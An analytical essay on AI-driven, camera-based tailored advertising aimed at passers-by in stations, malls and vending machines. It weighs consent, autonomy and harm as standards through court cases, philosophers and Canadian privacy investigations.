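# Personalised AI persuasion aimed at passers-by: consent, autonomy and harm as standards

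## Tailored persuasion in shared spaces and three ways to judge it

Digital signage is the trade term for networked screens whose content an operator can change remotely or in real time. These screens hang in stations, malls, pharmacies and lobbies. Some now have a camera and software that estimates who is standing in front and picks an advertisement to suit them. Vending machines, phones, robots and chatbots can do related things, often to people who never chose to deal with them.

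In an ordinary case, a commuter crossing a station concourse glances at a screen much like those that Toronto's commuters walk past. A camera in the frame records her face, software estimates that she is a woman in her late thirties, and within a few seconds the screen switches from an advertisement for a games console to one for a mortgage. She did not sign up for this, and she can avoid the screen tomorrow only by finding another way to work. She is a passer-by, a person whom a system reaches in a shared space although she has not chosen to use the system. A shared space is a place that people must use for other purposes, such as a street, a station, a mall, a campus or a public forum. What standard of manipulation should govern persuasion that people have not opted into and can avoid only by leaving?

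### From the camera to the advertisement

The chain begins with a sensor, which can be cheap. *Smart Screens That See* (Scott, 2026), a white paper sponsored by the Taiwanese signage firm CAYIN, describes a product that needs only a standard camera plugged into the media player behind the screen. Software then searches the picture for a face. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described the typical sequence in *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021). The billboard's software detects an "engaged" passer-by, captures an image of the face and turns it into a biometric template, a set of measurements of the facial features. CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, has developed a billboard that also uses face and body analysis to find viewers who are paying attention.

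The software estimates attributes from the face. The ICO's list of these includes age, sex, gender, ethnicity, race, and styles or brands of clothing. The software then uses the estimates to choose the message. The vendor Advertima describes sorting people within milliseconds into segments such as "Males 26-40" and playing an advertisement that fits. In Scott's examples, a pharmacy screen shows an older adult larger type and promotions for seniors, and a bank's screen offers college funding, mortgages or retirement plans depending on the viewer's age bracket.

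After the advertisement has played, the system logs who watched and for how long, and the operator adjusts it. Shawn Spooner, chief technology officer of the outdoor advertising firm Billups, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that he can now see which copy works better for which audience and change it "on the fly". Billups once used a heat map of where attention fell on a fashion brand's advertisements and found that the logo was too small. The brand enlarged it, and by Billups's measure the advertisements did better. An operator can make such changes without knowing why a message works, using only a record of which version held people's attention longer. That record does not show whether the version informed people or merely caught their attention.

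Software can misjudge who is watching. Cambosa (2025), in *JCDecaux Transport completes AI audience measurement pilot for MTR Advertising in HK*, reports on cameras at Tsim Sha Tsui, a metro station in Hong Kong, where the research firm Ipsos audited the results. The software's age estimates differed by about 4.5 years on average from a manual assessment, not from viewers' dates of birth. An error of that size hardly matters for a mortgage advertisement, but it matters more for alcohol or gambling because it can put a fifteen-year-old in the bracket for young adults.

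Targeting is one of four uses that the ICO distinguishes. The owner of a screen can count passers-by, which helps to price the space, or measure attention, such as how long people linger. A camera can also start an interactive display that invites a response, or select an advertisement for the kind of person passing. Counting and measuring attention still matter for persuasion, even though they don't change the message at the moment of viewing, because they supply the figures for adjusting it later. The ICO also notes that such equipment can be capable of real-time targeting even where the owner wants only analysis.

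### Detection and recognition

Companies in this business insist that face detection is different from face recognition. Face detection finds a face in an image and may estimate age, sex or mood without naming the person. Face recognition matches a face to a known individual. Vice reported that two large British billboard owners, Ocean Outdoor and Clear Channel, use tools from the French firm Quividi. Computing's *UK billboard advertisers abusing personal data, report* quotes a Quividi spokeswoman as saying that detection "only looks for the presence of a face". But Quividi told Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organisation, that its software also registers how long an anonymous person stays engaged and estimates basic demographic characteristics.

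The ICO treats placing a face in a category, such as an age group, as a function of facial recognition technology, alongside identifying someone. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that a screen uses no facial recognition by the vendor's own definition, even though the same screen does by the ICO's. The ICO also cites a warning from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, that a billboard could store customers' templates and use them to target the same people again on a return visit or at another site. This falls between categorising and identifying people, because nobody would need to know the customers' names.

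Whether software can identify someone matters a great deal for privacy but much less for judging persuasion. A commuter sees a mortgage advertisement because software estimated that she was in her late thirties, and the advertisement would have worked on her in the same way if the software had known who she was.

### Place, group and individual

Messages can be tailored more or less precisely, and the coarsest tailoring is by place. The moving company PODS and its agency Tombras drove a truck with a digital billboard through all 299 of New York City's neighbourhoods in 29 hours. They had given Google's Gemini model brand guidelines, marketing plans and transcripts of talks with the company's leaders. Gemini wrote more than 6,000 headlines along the way, adjusted for the neighbourhood, the hour, the weather, the traffic and subway delays, but everyone on the same street saw the same headline.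 One read, "73 degrees out? Spend the day at Coney Island, not hauling boxes."

Tailoring to a group requires a guess about who is present, but the guess need not come from faces. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also describes a campaign for the carmaker Kia in which cameras at charging stations recognised the type of vehicle plugged in. Drivers of other makes saw an advertisement that stressed the third row of seats their cars lacked. Kia drivers saw a compliment on their choice, and then the newer model. The guess can also come from phone data. Big Brother Watch (2022), a British privacy campaign group, found that advertising companies combine location data with profiles such as "18-24-year-old cinema-goers" to predict which billboards a group will walk past. It counted at least eight million British phones sending data to Adsquare, a firm whose models make these predictions.

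Advertisers were tailoring messages to individuals in public before the current wave of AI. In 2009 the oil company Castrol ran a campaign in London that used roadside cameras to read the number plates of passing cars. According to Research Live (2010), the campaign matched each plate to the car's make and model in official licensing data, then displayed the plate on a billboard next to the right Castrol oil for that car. The licensing agency opened an investigation into how Castrol had obtained the data.

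Older screens choose from a stock of finished advertisements, so the number of versions people have made limits how finely they can tailor. Generative AI mostly removes that limit by writing the text on the spot. PODS tailored its text only to the neighbourhood, but the same method could produce a line for each segment or, given enough data, for each person.

The other addition is a screen that can hold a conversation. Outsmart's *Finland debuts what may be the world’s first public conversational digital display* (2026) describes a pilot by the grocery chain K-Supermarket in malls in Helsinki, Lappeenranta and Tampere. When a passer-by walks up and speaks, a voice model draws on a recipe database and an animated shop assistant suggests something that fits the request. The shopper supplies the personal detail herself, whereas a camera would have to guess it. Falconer's *Boston Logan introduces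 Amelia* (2026) reports that the airport introduced a life-size talking avatar in September 2026, though its job is to help passengers rather than sell to them. The Finnish pilot is more sophisticated than the commuter's screen, but it is a milder case because the person starts the conversation. That reason would not apply to a talking screen that spoke first.

### What operates in 2026 and what vendors advertise

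In *Live facial recognition*, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) calls the technology "not commonplace in advertising", although sales material makes camera-driven advertising sound universal. The ICO's evidence in 2021 was consistent with the ASA's view. Of the 14 deployments and proposals the ICO had examined, 11 involved surveillance, and it had reviewed only one impact assessment for advertising.

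Cameras that measure audiences are better documented. The Hong Kong pilot, which finished by December 2025, recorded footfall, direction of movement, estimated demographics and engagement with the screen. Cambosa mentions no targeting. In the United States, the mall owner Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield has nearly 300 eight-foot screens, each with two cameras for audience measurement, across ten malls, according to Creative Magazine's *Westfield Launches Westfield Rise*. Big Brother Watch's *Digital billboards the “height of surveillance capitalism”* (2025) objected to screens, installed in hundreds of apartment buildings, that can monitor how residents respond to advertisements.

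Advertisers also target people by appearance, though the evidence for this is thinner. In France the same mall owner sells advertisers access to 600 shopper profiles. RTIH's *Westfield Rise delivers precision advertising across shopping centres based on customer profiles* reports the company's claim that it can segment every visitor using video analysis of age, gender and clothing, together with footfall and store visits. Advertisers use the profiles to choose screens and times, rather than to change what a screen shows in response to the person in front of it. The best evidence for screens that react in this way is Big Brother Watch's finding that British screens had in the past changed advertisements according to the mood, gender or age of the crowd, without anyone being told. The group identified screens with this capability in Manchester, Birmingham and two large London shopping centres.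 It is unclear how many use it today.

The vendor EasySignage says in *AI Digital Signage for DOOH Advertising* that its signage can detect age, gender and emotion from up to six metres away, with all data anonymised. Solution House Software claims in a press release from Johannesburg, *Cracking the retail conversion code* (2026), to measure the "exact age, gender and emotional response" of shoppers. The claim to measure exact age is hard to reconcile with the average error of four and a half years in an audited system. The claims about emotion deserve more caution, because the Ipsos audit in Hong Kong supported measurements of movement, sex and age but not mood.

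Figures on persuasive effect come almost entirely from the sellers. Consumer NZ repeats Quividi's claims that people watch targeted advertisements 29% longer than others and that sales rise by as much as 24%. Vistar Media, whose software chose the Kia advertisements, credits the campaign with 8% more sales. PODS reports 60% more visits to its website in a week than the year before, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the tailored headlines from the novelty of the truck. The cameras exist and targeting is on sale, but how much tailoring adds to an ordinary poster is unknown.

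### Why a station differs from a website

Tailored advertising is routine on the web, but a station may need its own standard because commuters have less control over the advertising they see there. Someone who dislikes the advertisements on an app can usually change a setting, log out or delete the app, but a commuter has no account or settings page for a station screen. The ICO makes the same point about cameras in public places generally, which capture everyone within range, often without their "awareness, choice or control".

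A screen in a shared space also addresses several people at once. Quividi claims to scan up to 100 faces at a time, Vice reported, but the screen can show only one advertisement. That advertisement will suit some of the crowd and miss the rest, and people standing together can all see what the software has inferred about one of them. The phone users behind Adsquare's profiles agreed, at least on paper, to share their data, though Big Brother Watch disputes that dense small print amounts to agreement. People who agreed to nothing also see the billboards that those profiles steer. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Motherboard, in remarks repeated by Computing, that tailored billboards erode "the concept of public places", because it is hard for strangers to interact casually when content is targeted and they know they are being watched.

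Messages in shared spaces are also harder to avoid than those online. A browser tab can simply be closed, but a commuter would have to miss her train to get away from a station screen. A driver at a charging point has to stay until the battery is full, and the residents of an apartment block would have to move house to avoid a screen in their building. People who cannot avoid a message without giving up what they came to do are a captive audience.

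The existing rules deal mainly with the camera. The ASA explains that when an advertiser processes personal data to serve an advertisement, the UK advertising code requires it to have a legal basis for using the data and to be open about that use. The advertisement must also meet the rest of the code, like any other. On that account, matching the message to the viewer adds no duties beyond those that come with using the camera.

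### Persuasion, manipulation and three accounts of the wrong

Persuasion is any deliberate attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers and designers dispute the exact definition. Tailoring a message does not by itself make it manipulative. A pharmacy screen that shows larger type to an older customer makes its message easier to judge. A screen that offered a loan only after detecting signs of distress would also be tailoring its message, but would come much closer to manipulation. There are three competing accounts of what, if anything, is wrong when a system tailors its influence to a passer-by.

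On the consent-based account, tailored influence is wrong when its target has not agreed to it. Agreement can be express, given by a clear act after the person has learned what she is agreeing to, or implied, inferred from conduct such as walking into a mall. On this account, the commuter's case depends on whether she agreed to have a machine assess her and tailor its message to her, and whether anything she did could fairly count as agreeing.

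Under the autonomy-based account, influence is wrong when it undermines a person's control over her own attention or decisions. Her signature on a consent form does not settle whether it has. In the commuter's case, the question is whether she still decided for herself what to look at and what to think about the mortgage.

On the harm-based account, influence is wrong when it leaves people worse off, or is likely to, in money, health, safety or some other way that matters to them. A defender of this account would ask whom the mortgage advertisement harmed, and how much, compared with what they would otherwise have seen.

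## Streetcar loudspeakers and billboard bans: older answers for audiences that cannot leave

Commuters heard advertising they could not switch off long before screens had cameras. In February 1949 Capital Transit, the private company that ran nearly all of Washington's streetcars and buses, began regular broadcasts from a local FM station through loudspeakers in its vehicles, usually six per vehicle. About 90% of the airtime was music, and the rest was split equally between announcements, such as news and weather, and commercials of 15 to 30 seconds, which took up about three minutes an hour. By that autumn the company had 212 radios in service and was guaranteed $15,264 a year from them. It stood to earn at least $108,000 a year if it installed 1,500.

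Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, went to court, saying that they had to compete with the radio to hold a conversation and that the company was invading their privacy by making them listen. In *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them about the commercials and announcements. The station was selling advertisers, in part, the passengers' inability to leave. The court quoted its publicity, which promised "a guaranteed audience", and noted that people in the trade called the passengers a "captive audience".

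The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952). The passengers relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth, which protects liberty, but these restrain only the federal government, not private companies. Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that the government was involved, mainly because a public regulator had investigated the broadcasts and let them continue. A shopping mall's screens would usually have no such regulator, so a shopper's claim would usually fail for lack of government involvement before a court considered whether the screens violated either amendment.

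Burton then held that a person's privacy, however complete at home, is limited on a public vehicle by the rights of others. He reasoned that letting a single objector stop the radio would override both the other passengers and a regulator that had held hearings. He compared the broadcasts to moving a stop, which suits most riders and inconveniences a few. He offered no opinion on whether radio in streetcars was desirable, leaving that to the company, the public and the regulator.

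The main evidence of what the public wanted was a survey that Edward G. Doody & Company carried out aboard radio-equipped vehicles over a week in October 1949. Of the riders interviewed, 76.3% were in favour, 13.9% did not care and 3.2% did not know. The interviewers asked the remaining 6.6% whether they would still object if the majority wanted the radio. More than half said they would not, which left 3% firmly opposed. Committed objectors were plainly few, but these figures somewhat overstate acceptance. The interviewers missed anyone who had already stopped riding the streetcars because of the noise, and their follow-up question measured deference to a majority rather than willingness to listen.

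Justice William O. Douglas dissented on their behalf. He accepted that anyone who enters a public place gives up some privacy and has to bear the noise of the crowd. But he denied that riders had chosen the radio by boarding, because many thousands of them had no other practical way to get to work, and circumstances can compel people as much as orders can. A diner who dislikes the music can leave the restaurant, but the man on the streetcar can only listen or "try not to listen". In terms of the consent-based account, Douglas was rejecting implied consent, because buying a ticket shows little more than a need to travel.

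He also thought it didn't matter that the programmes were harmless, since a company or government that can make people hear music can later make them hear politics. Justice Hugo Black accepted the music but would have ruled out news, speeches and propaganda. Justice Felix Frankfurter took no part, explaining that he was "a victim of the practice" and felt too strongly about it to judge. Courts and scholars have cited the case more than 1,000 times, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, as often for the dissent as for the majority opinion.

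### Averting one's eyes

The streetcar riders were an unusually clear case of a captive audience because people cannot close their ears. Captivity is harder to judge when the message is visual. Paul Robert Cohen was sentenced to 30 days in jail for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft in a Los Angeles courthouse corridor. California argued, among other things, that he had thrust the words on people who could not avoid them. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that visitors could protect themselves "simply by averting their eyes", unlike householders with a sound truck blaring outside. He concluded that the government could silence a speaker to spare an unwilling audience only if the speech invaded substantial privacy interests "in an essentially intolerable manner". He warned that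 a looser rule would allow a majority to silence dissidents as a matter of taste.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered advertising on public transport in *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974). Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio state legislature in 1970, wanted to buy placard space on the city's rapid transit line. The city refused because it took no political advertising, although it sold the same space to cigarette and liquor companies, banks and churches. Lehman lost by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed on the reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun and three colleagues saw the placards as part of a commercial business, whose managers could reasonably avoid charges of favouritism and the risk of imposing on captive riders. Douglas, who cast the fifth vote, repeated his dissent from the streetcar case. He thought it made no difference that a placard was silent. He also thought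 commercial advertisements could be as intrusive as political ones, but the Court had not been asked to rule on the commercial ones.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that riders could look away from a placard they disliked, whereas they could not escape a loudspeaker. He also pointed out that the city had refused Lehman space on the outside of its cars, where the riders were not the audience. The outcome was awkward because the city kept a candidate's name away from riders on the grounds that they were captive, yet continued to show them liquor advertisements.

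Douglas had joined Harlan's opinion in *Cohen* three years earlier, but he does not mention it in his *Lehman* opinion. The two votes are easier to reconcile if an audience's captivity depends on how long it is exposed as well as on whether the message is seen or heard. A visitor passes a man in a corridor within seconds, but a commuter may sit opposite the same placard for the whole ride, twice a day.

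Brennan's answer works for a placard because a placard cannot affect a rider who looks away. A commuter can also avoid an advertisement on a screen with a camera by looking away, but the camera can still record that she lost interest, and the operator can use that record to hold the next person's attention longer. If the screen also moves or brightens to regain her attention, it begins to resemble what designers call the captive-audience dark pattern, the use of a display to exploit people who cannot leave.

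### Feinberg's balancing test

The judges were deciding what the American constitution permits. In *Offense to Others* (1985), the philosopher Joel Feinberg asked more generally when the criminal law may stop conduct that harms nobody but that other people find very unpleasant. He asked readers to imagine a bus ride on which fellow passengers behave in 31 increasingly revolting ways. The Open University stresses that the rider is free to get off, but only at great inconvenience.

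Feinberg took his method from nuisance law, under which courts weigh a neighbour's smoke or noise against the usefulness of whatever produces it. According to Brubaker's 1986 review of *Offense to Others*, Feinberg weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on the offence's intensity and duration, how easily people can avoid it and whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily. Reasonableness depends on the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its value to society, the nature of the place, whether the person could do the same thing elsewhere with less offence, and whether spite is among the motives.

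Feinberg's earlier chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, stated two conditions more bluntly. The standard of universality requires that the conduct would offend almost anyone picked at random from the whole nation. Under the standard of reasonable avoidability, nobody has a right to protection from an experience she can avoid without unreasonable effort or inconvenience. Having to leave a bus counts as unreasonable.

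An ordinary mortgage poster in a station passes this test easily. It makes no noise, commuters can ignore it, and hardly anyone minds it. It also helps the advertiser earn a living and brings the station rent. Feinberg's example of one that fails is an obscene billboard in Times Square, which people would see before they could look away as they came "blinking out of the subway stations". A billboard fails in this way only if it shows something that nearly everyone finds offensive.

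The streetcar loudspeaker looks much worse until universality is considered. A rider with a half-hour journey would hear about a minute and a half of commercials within half an hour of sound she had not chosen, and she could avoid it only by getting off. Capital Transit also had a less intrusive way to sell advertising, because streetcars had carried placards for years. But if Doody's survey was even roughly right, the broadcasts were nowhere near offending almost everyone. Pollak would therefore lose under Feinberg's standard too, because so few riders minded, whereas Burton's reason was that riders have limited privacy in public.

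With a screen that reacts to the viewer, neither the viewer nor the advertiser has much at stake. Each exposure lasts seconds, and the advertisement may be pleasant. The commuter can look away from it but cannot so easily escape the camera, and she never agreed to either. The advertiser could show everybody the same advertisement, so only the extra benefit of tailoring counts in its favour, and that benefit is still unknown.

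Feinberg measures seriousness by what people feel. A commuter who does not know that software has assessed her feels no offence, so under his test her situation adds nothing to the case against the screen. If the operator then puts up an honest notice, some commuters will be annoyed, and the case against the screen becomes stronger than it was when the operator kept quiet. This is a serious defect in a test for manipulation, which often depends on its target not noticing, though it may be tolerable in a test for public nudity or foul smells, which people can hardly fail to notice.

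Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, argue that Feinberg gives feelings too much weight because he never asks whether people have good reason to be affronted. They say this risks "aesthetic majoritarianism", in which enough people could get begging outlawed because they find beggars irritating. In their example, a stranger who hates a man's garish orange tie has no complaint, but shipmates who must spend three months in a submarine with him do, because their confinement gives them a claim on his consideration. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, adds that rules against offence can make people quicker to take offence.

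Simester and von Hirsch would require a wrong in addition to the affront, so their test would still not cover a screen that nobody noticed. But someone who cannot leave has a claim not to have her reactions secretly measured and used to influence her, whether or not she finds out. Avoidability and the availability of a gentler alternative remain useful tests of whether an operator has respected that claim, and are much better tests than the number of people who complain.

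### Deciding for everyone at once

A streetcar loudspeaker plays to everyone in the car or to no one. Similarly, a station operator cannot remove a screen for commuters who object and keep it for those who accept it. Asking each person for consent is therefore not a practical way to decide whether to allow either one, and if no public body decides, the property owner will.

Some cities have taken that decision away from the owners. São Paulo's Clean City law, passed in 2006 and in effect from January 2007, banned billboards throughout Brazil's largest city and limited the size of shop signs. In November 2014 the French city of Grenoble announced that it would not renew its street-advertising contract with JCDecaux, and more than 300 advertising panels came down over the following months. But Grenoble's tram and bus shelters kept their advertisements, which came under a separate contract,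 and São Paulo later allowed advertising back on bus shelters and street clocks.

San Diego had tried something similar in the 1970s, with an ordinance that barred most billboards but also made exceptions for signs at bus stops, inside shopping malls and on public vehicles. Those are places where people have to wait or sit and have the least chance of getting away from a message. The exceptions make sense because the city wanted to reduce distraction for drivers and improve the look of its streets. It was not trying to protect captive audiences, and a ban designed for a city's appearance can leave them with as much advertising as before.

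The U.S. Supreme Court struck down San Diego's billboard ordinance in *Metromedia v. San Diego* (1981) but left cities considerable power over billboards. Justice Byron White, writing for four justices, reasoned that a city may regulate a billboard as a large structure that distracts drivers, but has no comparable interest in controlling its message. He found the ban on advertising goods sold elsewhere constitutional because it directly served substantial public aims and went no further than necessary. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed on that point, making five votes.

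San Diego lost *Metromedia, Inc. v. City of San Diego* because of how its billboard ban treated noncommercial messages. A shopkeeper could put up a sign for his own goods but usually not for his political opinions, and the city allowed some kinds of noncommercial message while forbidding others. Local billboards had carried candidates' appeals, marriage proposals and denunciations of the United Nations. Brennan, who also voted against the city, doubted that officials could be trusted to sort commercial messages from the rest, and noted that San Diego had produced no evidence that billboards made its traffic more dangerous. Burger dissented because he thought the ruling stripped cities of the power to deal with hazards and eyesores. Three years later the justices upheld a Los Angeles ban on posting signs on public property, including political signs. Brennan protested that they had become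 too lenient towards speech restrictions meant to improve a city's appearance.

An American city could therefore probably ban a commercial screen from a street for being bright, large or ugly. A rule against screens that choose their message by reading the viewer's face would be harder to classify. The city could present it as a rule about equipment, but if its stated reason was that tailored advertisements persuade people unfairly, it would be regulating communication and would need better evidence than San Diego had. This gives lawmakers a reason to regulate the cameras rather than the persuasion.

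Deciding by vote also raises a moral difficulty, whatever the constitution allows. People can consent only for themselves, and someone who loses a vote has not consented. Pollak did not consent to the radio just because his neighbours enjoyed it. A station also serves children, tourists and people from other towns, who cannot vote in the city. Washington's residents did not elect a city government at the time of the broadcasts, so the collective judgement Burton deferred to came from an appointed regulator, supported by a survey.

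A defender of collective decisions can concede all of this and still argue that a vote, though it does not produce consent, is a fair way to settle how people use something they have to share, when no arrangement will suit everyone and leaving the choice to the owner would be less fair. Burton's comparison with moving a stop is sound to that extent, but it fails when the shared thing is designed to influence particular people. A majority of passengers can choose the music, but they cannot consent on a stranger's behalf to the company looking through her bag. Likewise, a city's voters can decide whether the concourse should have screens, but they cannot waive one commuter's claim against a screen that exploits what it detects about her.

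A vote to ban the advertisements is easier to defend than a vote to permit them, because commuters who miss them can find them on their phones, while those who dislike them would have to keep walking past. Bans have drawbacks for the public, including the loss of revenue that would otherwise hold down fares, and Lehman's case shows what can go wrong when officials choose which messages to exclude. These drawbacks are smallest when a ban covers only commercial advertising and leaves advertisers other ways to reach people.

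Voters would also need to know what they were permitting. The riders whom Doody's interviewers questioned in 1949 were sitting under the loudspeakers and could judge the broadcasts. Commuters asked the same questions about a screen that quietly adjusts to them could judge only the advertisements, because they would not see the adjustment.

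## Canada: mall directories, vending machines and station screens that read faces

Passers-by usually learn that a screen contains a camera only when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2018, a Reddit user posted a photograph of a screen at Chinook Centre, a mall in Calgary, showing computer code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The mall belonged to Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest commercial landlords. The company had put cameras in its directories, the touch-screen maps that visitors use to find shops. The cameras sat behind glass at the edge of the screen, where few people would notice them.

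The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) gives the findings of the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia. The software had run for about two months in 12 malls across the country, in roughly 60% of the directories. When it detected a face, it drew a box around the face and held the picture inside the box for a few milliseconds. A face-recognition program called FaceNet turned the picture into a numerical representation, a string of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. The software then overwrote the picture. It also estimated the visitor's sex and the probability that she belonged to each of eight age groups, the youngest being 0 to 2. It gave one visitor a 54% chance of being 38 to 43 and a 33% chance of being 48 to 53.

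Cadillac Fairview told the investigators that it kept only these anonymous estimates. The investigators then obtained the database from Mappedin, which supplied the directories, and found 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces, each recorded with a time, a camera and a mall. Mappedin could not say why it had kept them, because the programmer responsible had left. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Cadillac Fairview collected 5 million shoppers' images* (2020), the landlord said it had not known that the database existed. The headline is a little imprecise, because the system had deleted the images and counted a person who walked away and came back as a new face, so nobody knows how many shoppers the entries represent.

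The investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify shoppers. Cadillac Fairview wanted to know the number and general demographics of visitors to its malls.

### What would have counted as agreement

Cadillac Fairview argued mainly that it had collected no personal information and so didn't need consent. If it did need consent, it said, it had obtained it through its privacy policy. Stickers on the mall doors directed visitors to the policy but gave only "safety and security" as the reason for the cameras. The passage about using cameras to predict demographics came about 2,300 words into the 5,000-word policy. When investigators asked for a copy at the Toronto Eaton Centre, the employee at the desk seemed confused. On their second attempt, the employee printed a privacy statement instead of the full policy.

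Canadian law accepts implied consent in some situations. Alberta's statute, for example, treats people as consenting when they volunteer information for a particular purpose and it is reasonable that they would, as when a customer gives a shop her address for a delivery. But under the commissioners' guidelines, an organisation must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, people would not reasonably expect it to be collected, or collecting it leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. The commissioners judged the numerical representations of faces sensitive because a face is hard to change and easy to compare with pictures online. They also thought nobody searching a mall map would expect it to analyse her face.

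The company should therefore have asked each visitor for consent when she began to use the map, before capturing her image. It also needed to explain the request clearly, because federal law treats consent as valid only if people could be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. The commissioners suggested showing a message box when the software detected a face, and anyone who refused could still use the map. This suggestion has a small flaw, because the camera must already be capturing images to detect a face. Asking when the visitor first touches the screen would avoid this.

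A full consent-based account would also require that people be capable of consenting and able to withdraw their consent, conditions that the commissioners had less reason to discuss. A toddler cannot consent, though the software had an age group for toddlers, and a parent who presses "yes" for a child has not consented for the stranger standing behind them. Withdrawing consent would have been impossible in practice. Richard Zhang, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University who later gave expert evidence for Cadillac Fairview, had "close to zero confidence" that any shopper could find herself in the database. He offered this as evidence that the data were anonymous, but it also means that a shopper could not have identified her entry to have it removed.

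Cadillac Fairview rejected the findings. It had switched the software off in July 2018 and said it had no plans to bring it back. It promised to obtain "adequate consent" if it ever did, but refused to promise an express opt-in, calling the request speculative. The commissioners recorded the complaint as well-founded and resolved.

### Whether walking in counts as agreeing

The stickers on the doors rest on the idea that visitors agree to the mall's terms by entering. Many people find the argument for this natural: a mall is private property, its owner can set terms for entry, everybody knows that malls have cameras, and anyone who objects can shop somewhere else.

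Philosophers have long argued about the same inference on a larger scale. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who had never sworn allegiance to a government still had to obey it, because anyone who enjoys some part of a country's territory gives tacit, or implied, consent. He applied this even to someone "barely travelling freely on the highway". That traveller, who by using a road has supposedly agreed to be governed, is in much the same position as a passer-by in a station.

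David Hume replied in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying somewhere shows consent only if leaving is a real option. A labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot choose to emigrate. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's authority by staying. Hume added that a person can give implied consent only if he believes that the matter depends on his choice.

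The ship is too strong a comparison for the mall, because most shoppers could have gone elsewhere or asked someone where the shoe shop was. Hume's remark about belief is more damaging to the company, because a shopper who did not know about the camera could not have thought she had a choice about whether it analysed her face.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a board announces a new time for the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. Simmons thought the members had consented because they knew the chairman was asking for their consent, knew how to object, had a reasonable time to do so, and could tell when that time was up. Objecting must also be reasonably easy, and its consequences must not be extremely bad for the objector. If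 the chairman had told objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, the members' silence would not have been consent.

Unlike the board members, a shopper at a directory did not know that there was a question, so she had no time to answer it, and the company gave her no way to refuse the camera while using the map. But refusing would have caused her little inconvenience, and a clear sign on the screen could have fixed much of the rest of the problem. Joshua Cleaver and Curtis Kieres, two shoppers who later sued, both said they would not have used the directories if they had seen such a sign. Valid consent is fairly easy to obtain for a map that people can do without, but harder for most advertising screens, because nobody needs to touch them.

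Simmons also distinguished consenting from having a favourable attitude. Someone who would have agreed if asked has not consented. An operator therefore cannot use a survey showing that most shoppers don't mind as a substitute for asking them.

Defenders of implied consent can fairly answer that shop assistants routinely guess a customer's age and budget, and suggest something to suit, without asking permission. The main difference from the camera is that a customer can see the assistant looking at her, knows roughly what the assistant is doing, and can turn away. The assistant also doesn't store a numerical representation of her face.

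That reply depends on cameras remaining unfamiliar, and so did part of the commissioners' reasoning, which relied on what visitors would reasonably expect. If every mall map had a camera, people would come to expect one, and a regulator who looked only at expectations would have to demand less consent as the practice spread. Hume's objection would still apply, because getting used to the cameras would not give people a way to refuse them.

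### Snack machines and the milliseconds defence

In February 2024 one of 29 snack machines at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, broke down and displayed an error message containing the words "FacialRecognition.App". The machines' suppliers said that the cameras had collected nothing that required consent. Students complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, whose investigator, John Gayle, reconstructed what the machines did in *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025). The regulator had to revise the report in August 2025 because the university had named the wrong software company.

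The vending machines sent a continuous stream of video to software that ran two processes on every frame. One estimated demographics by finding a face, capturing the image, extracting the features and comparing them with a software library based on hundreds of thousands of faces. The other counted people by comparing each frame with the one before and adding anybody who did not match a person already there. When somebody bought a snack, the machine uploaded the time, the estimated age and sex, and the number of people present to a cloud service run by the manufacturer, Invenda.

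The estimates were rather poor by the university's account. The software produced an estimate at most 80% of the time and otherwise recorded "unknown". Its "accuracy confidence level" was 60 to 80%. If that level means the share of estimates that were right, the machines described roughly half to two-thirds of buyers correctly, at best.

The university argued that the optical sensor was too crude to count as a camera. Gayle disagreed. The software's documentation included a sample input image of photographic quality, and he cited research that puts the minimum for identifying an unfamiliar face at about 20 pixels across. The lower of the two resolutions in use was 640 pixels wide, so a face would reach that minimum by filling about 3% of the picture's width, and the face of a customer using the vending machine would fill far more.

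The university also argued that the machines recorded no information about anybody, because they permanently deleted each image after a few milliseconds. Cadillac Fairview had made a similar claim about its directories. Gayle rejected the argument for two reasons. Ontario's privacy law for public bodies covers the collection of personal information even when nobody records it. The processing was also less instantaneous than the university claimed, since software that compares one frame with another has to keep the earlier frame in memory. The machine held each image long enough to turn it into something else, and Gayle thought anyone whose face was in the image would call that collection.

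Waterloo is a clearer test of this defence than Cadillac Fairview, because Gayle found no evidence that the vendors had kept any personal information after the initial capture. His conclusion was right, at least on consent, because a picture that is quickly deleted has still been taken without asking the person in it. Quick deletion does reduce some risks, such as theft of the picture, and operators deserve credit for it. It does even less to address persuasion, because a screen that has estimated a viewer's age can choose her advertisement and delete her picture at the same moment.

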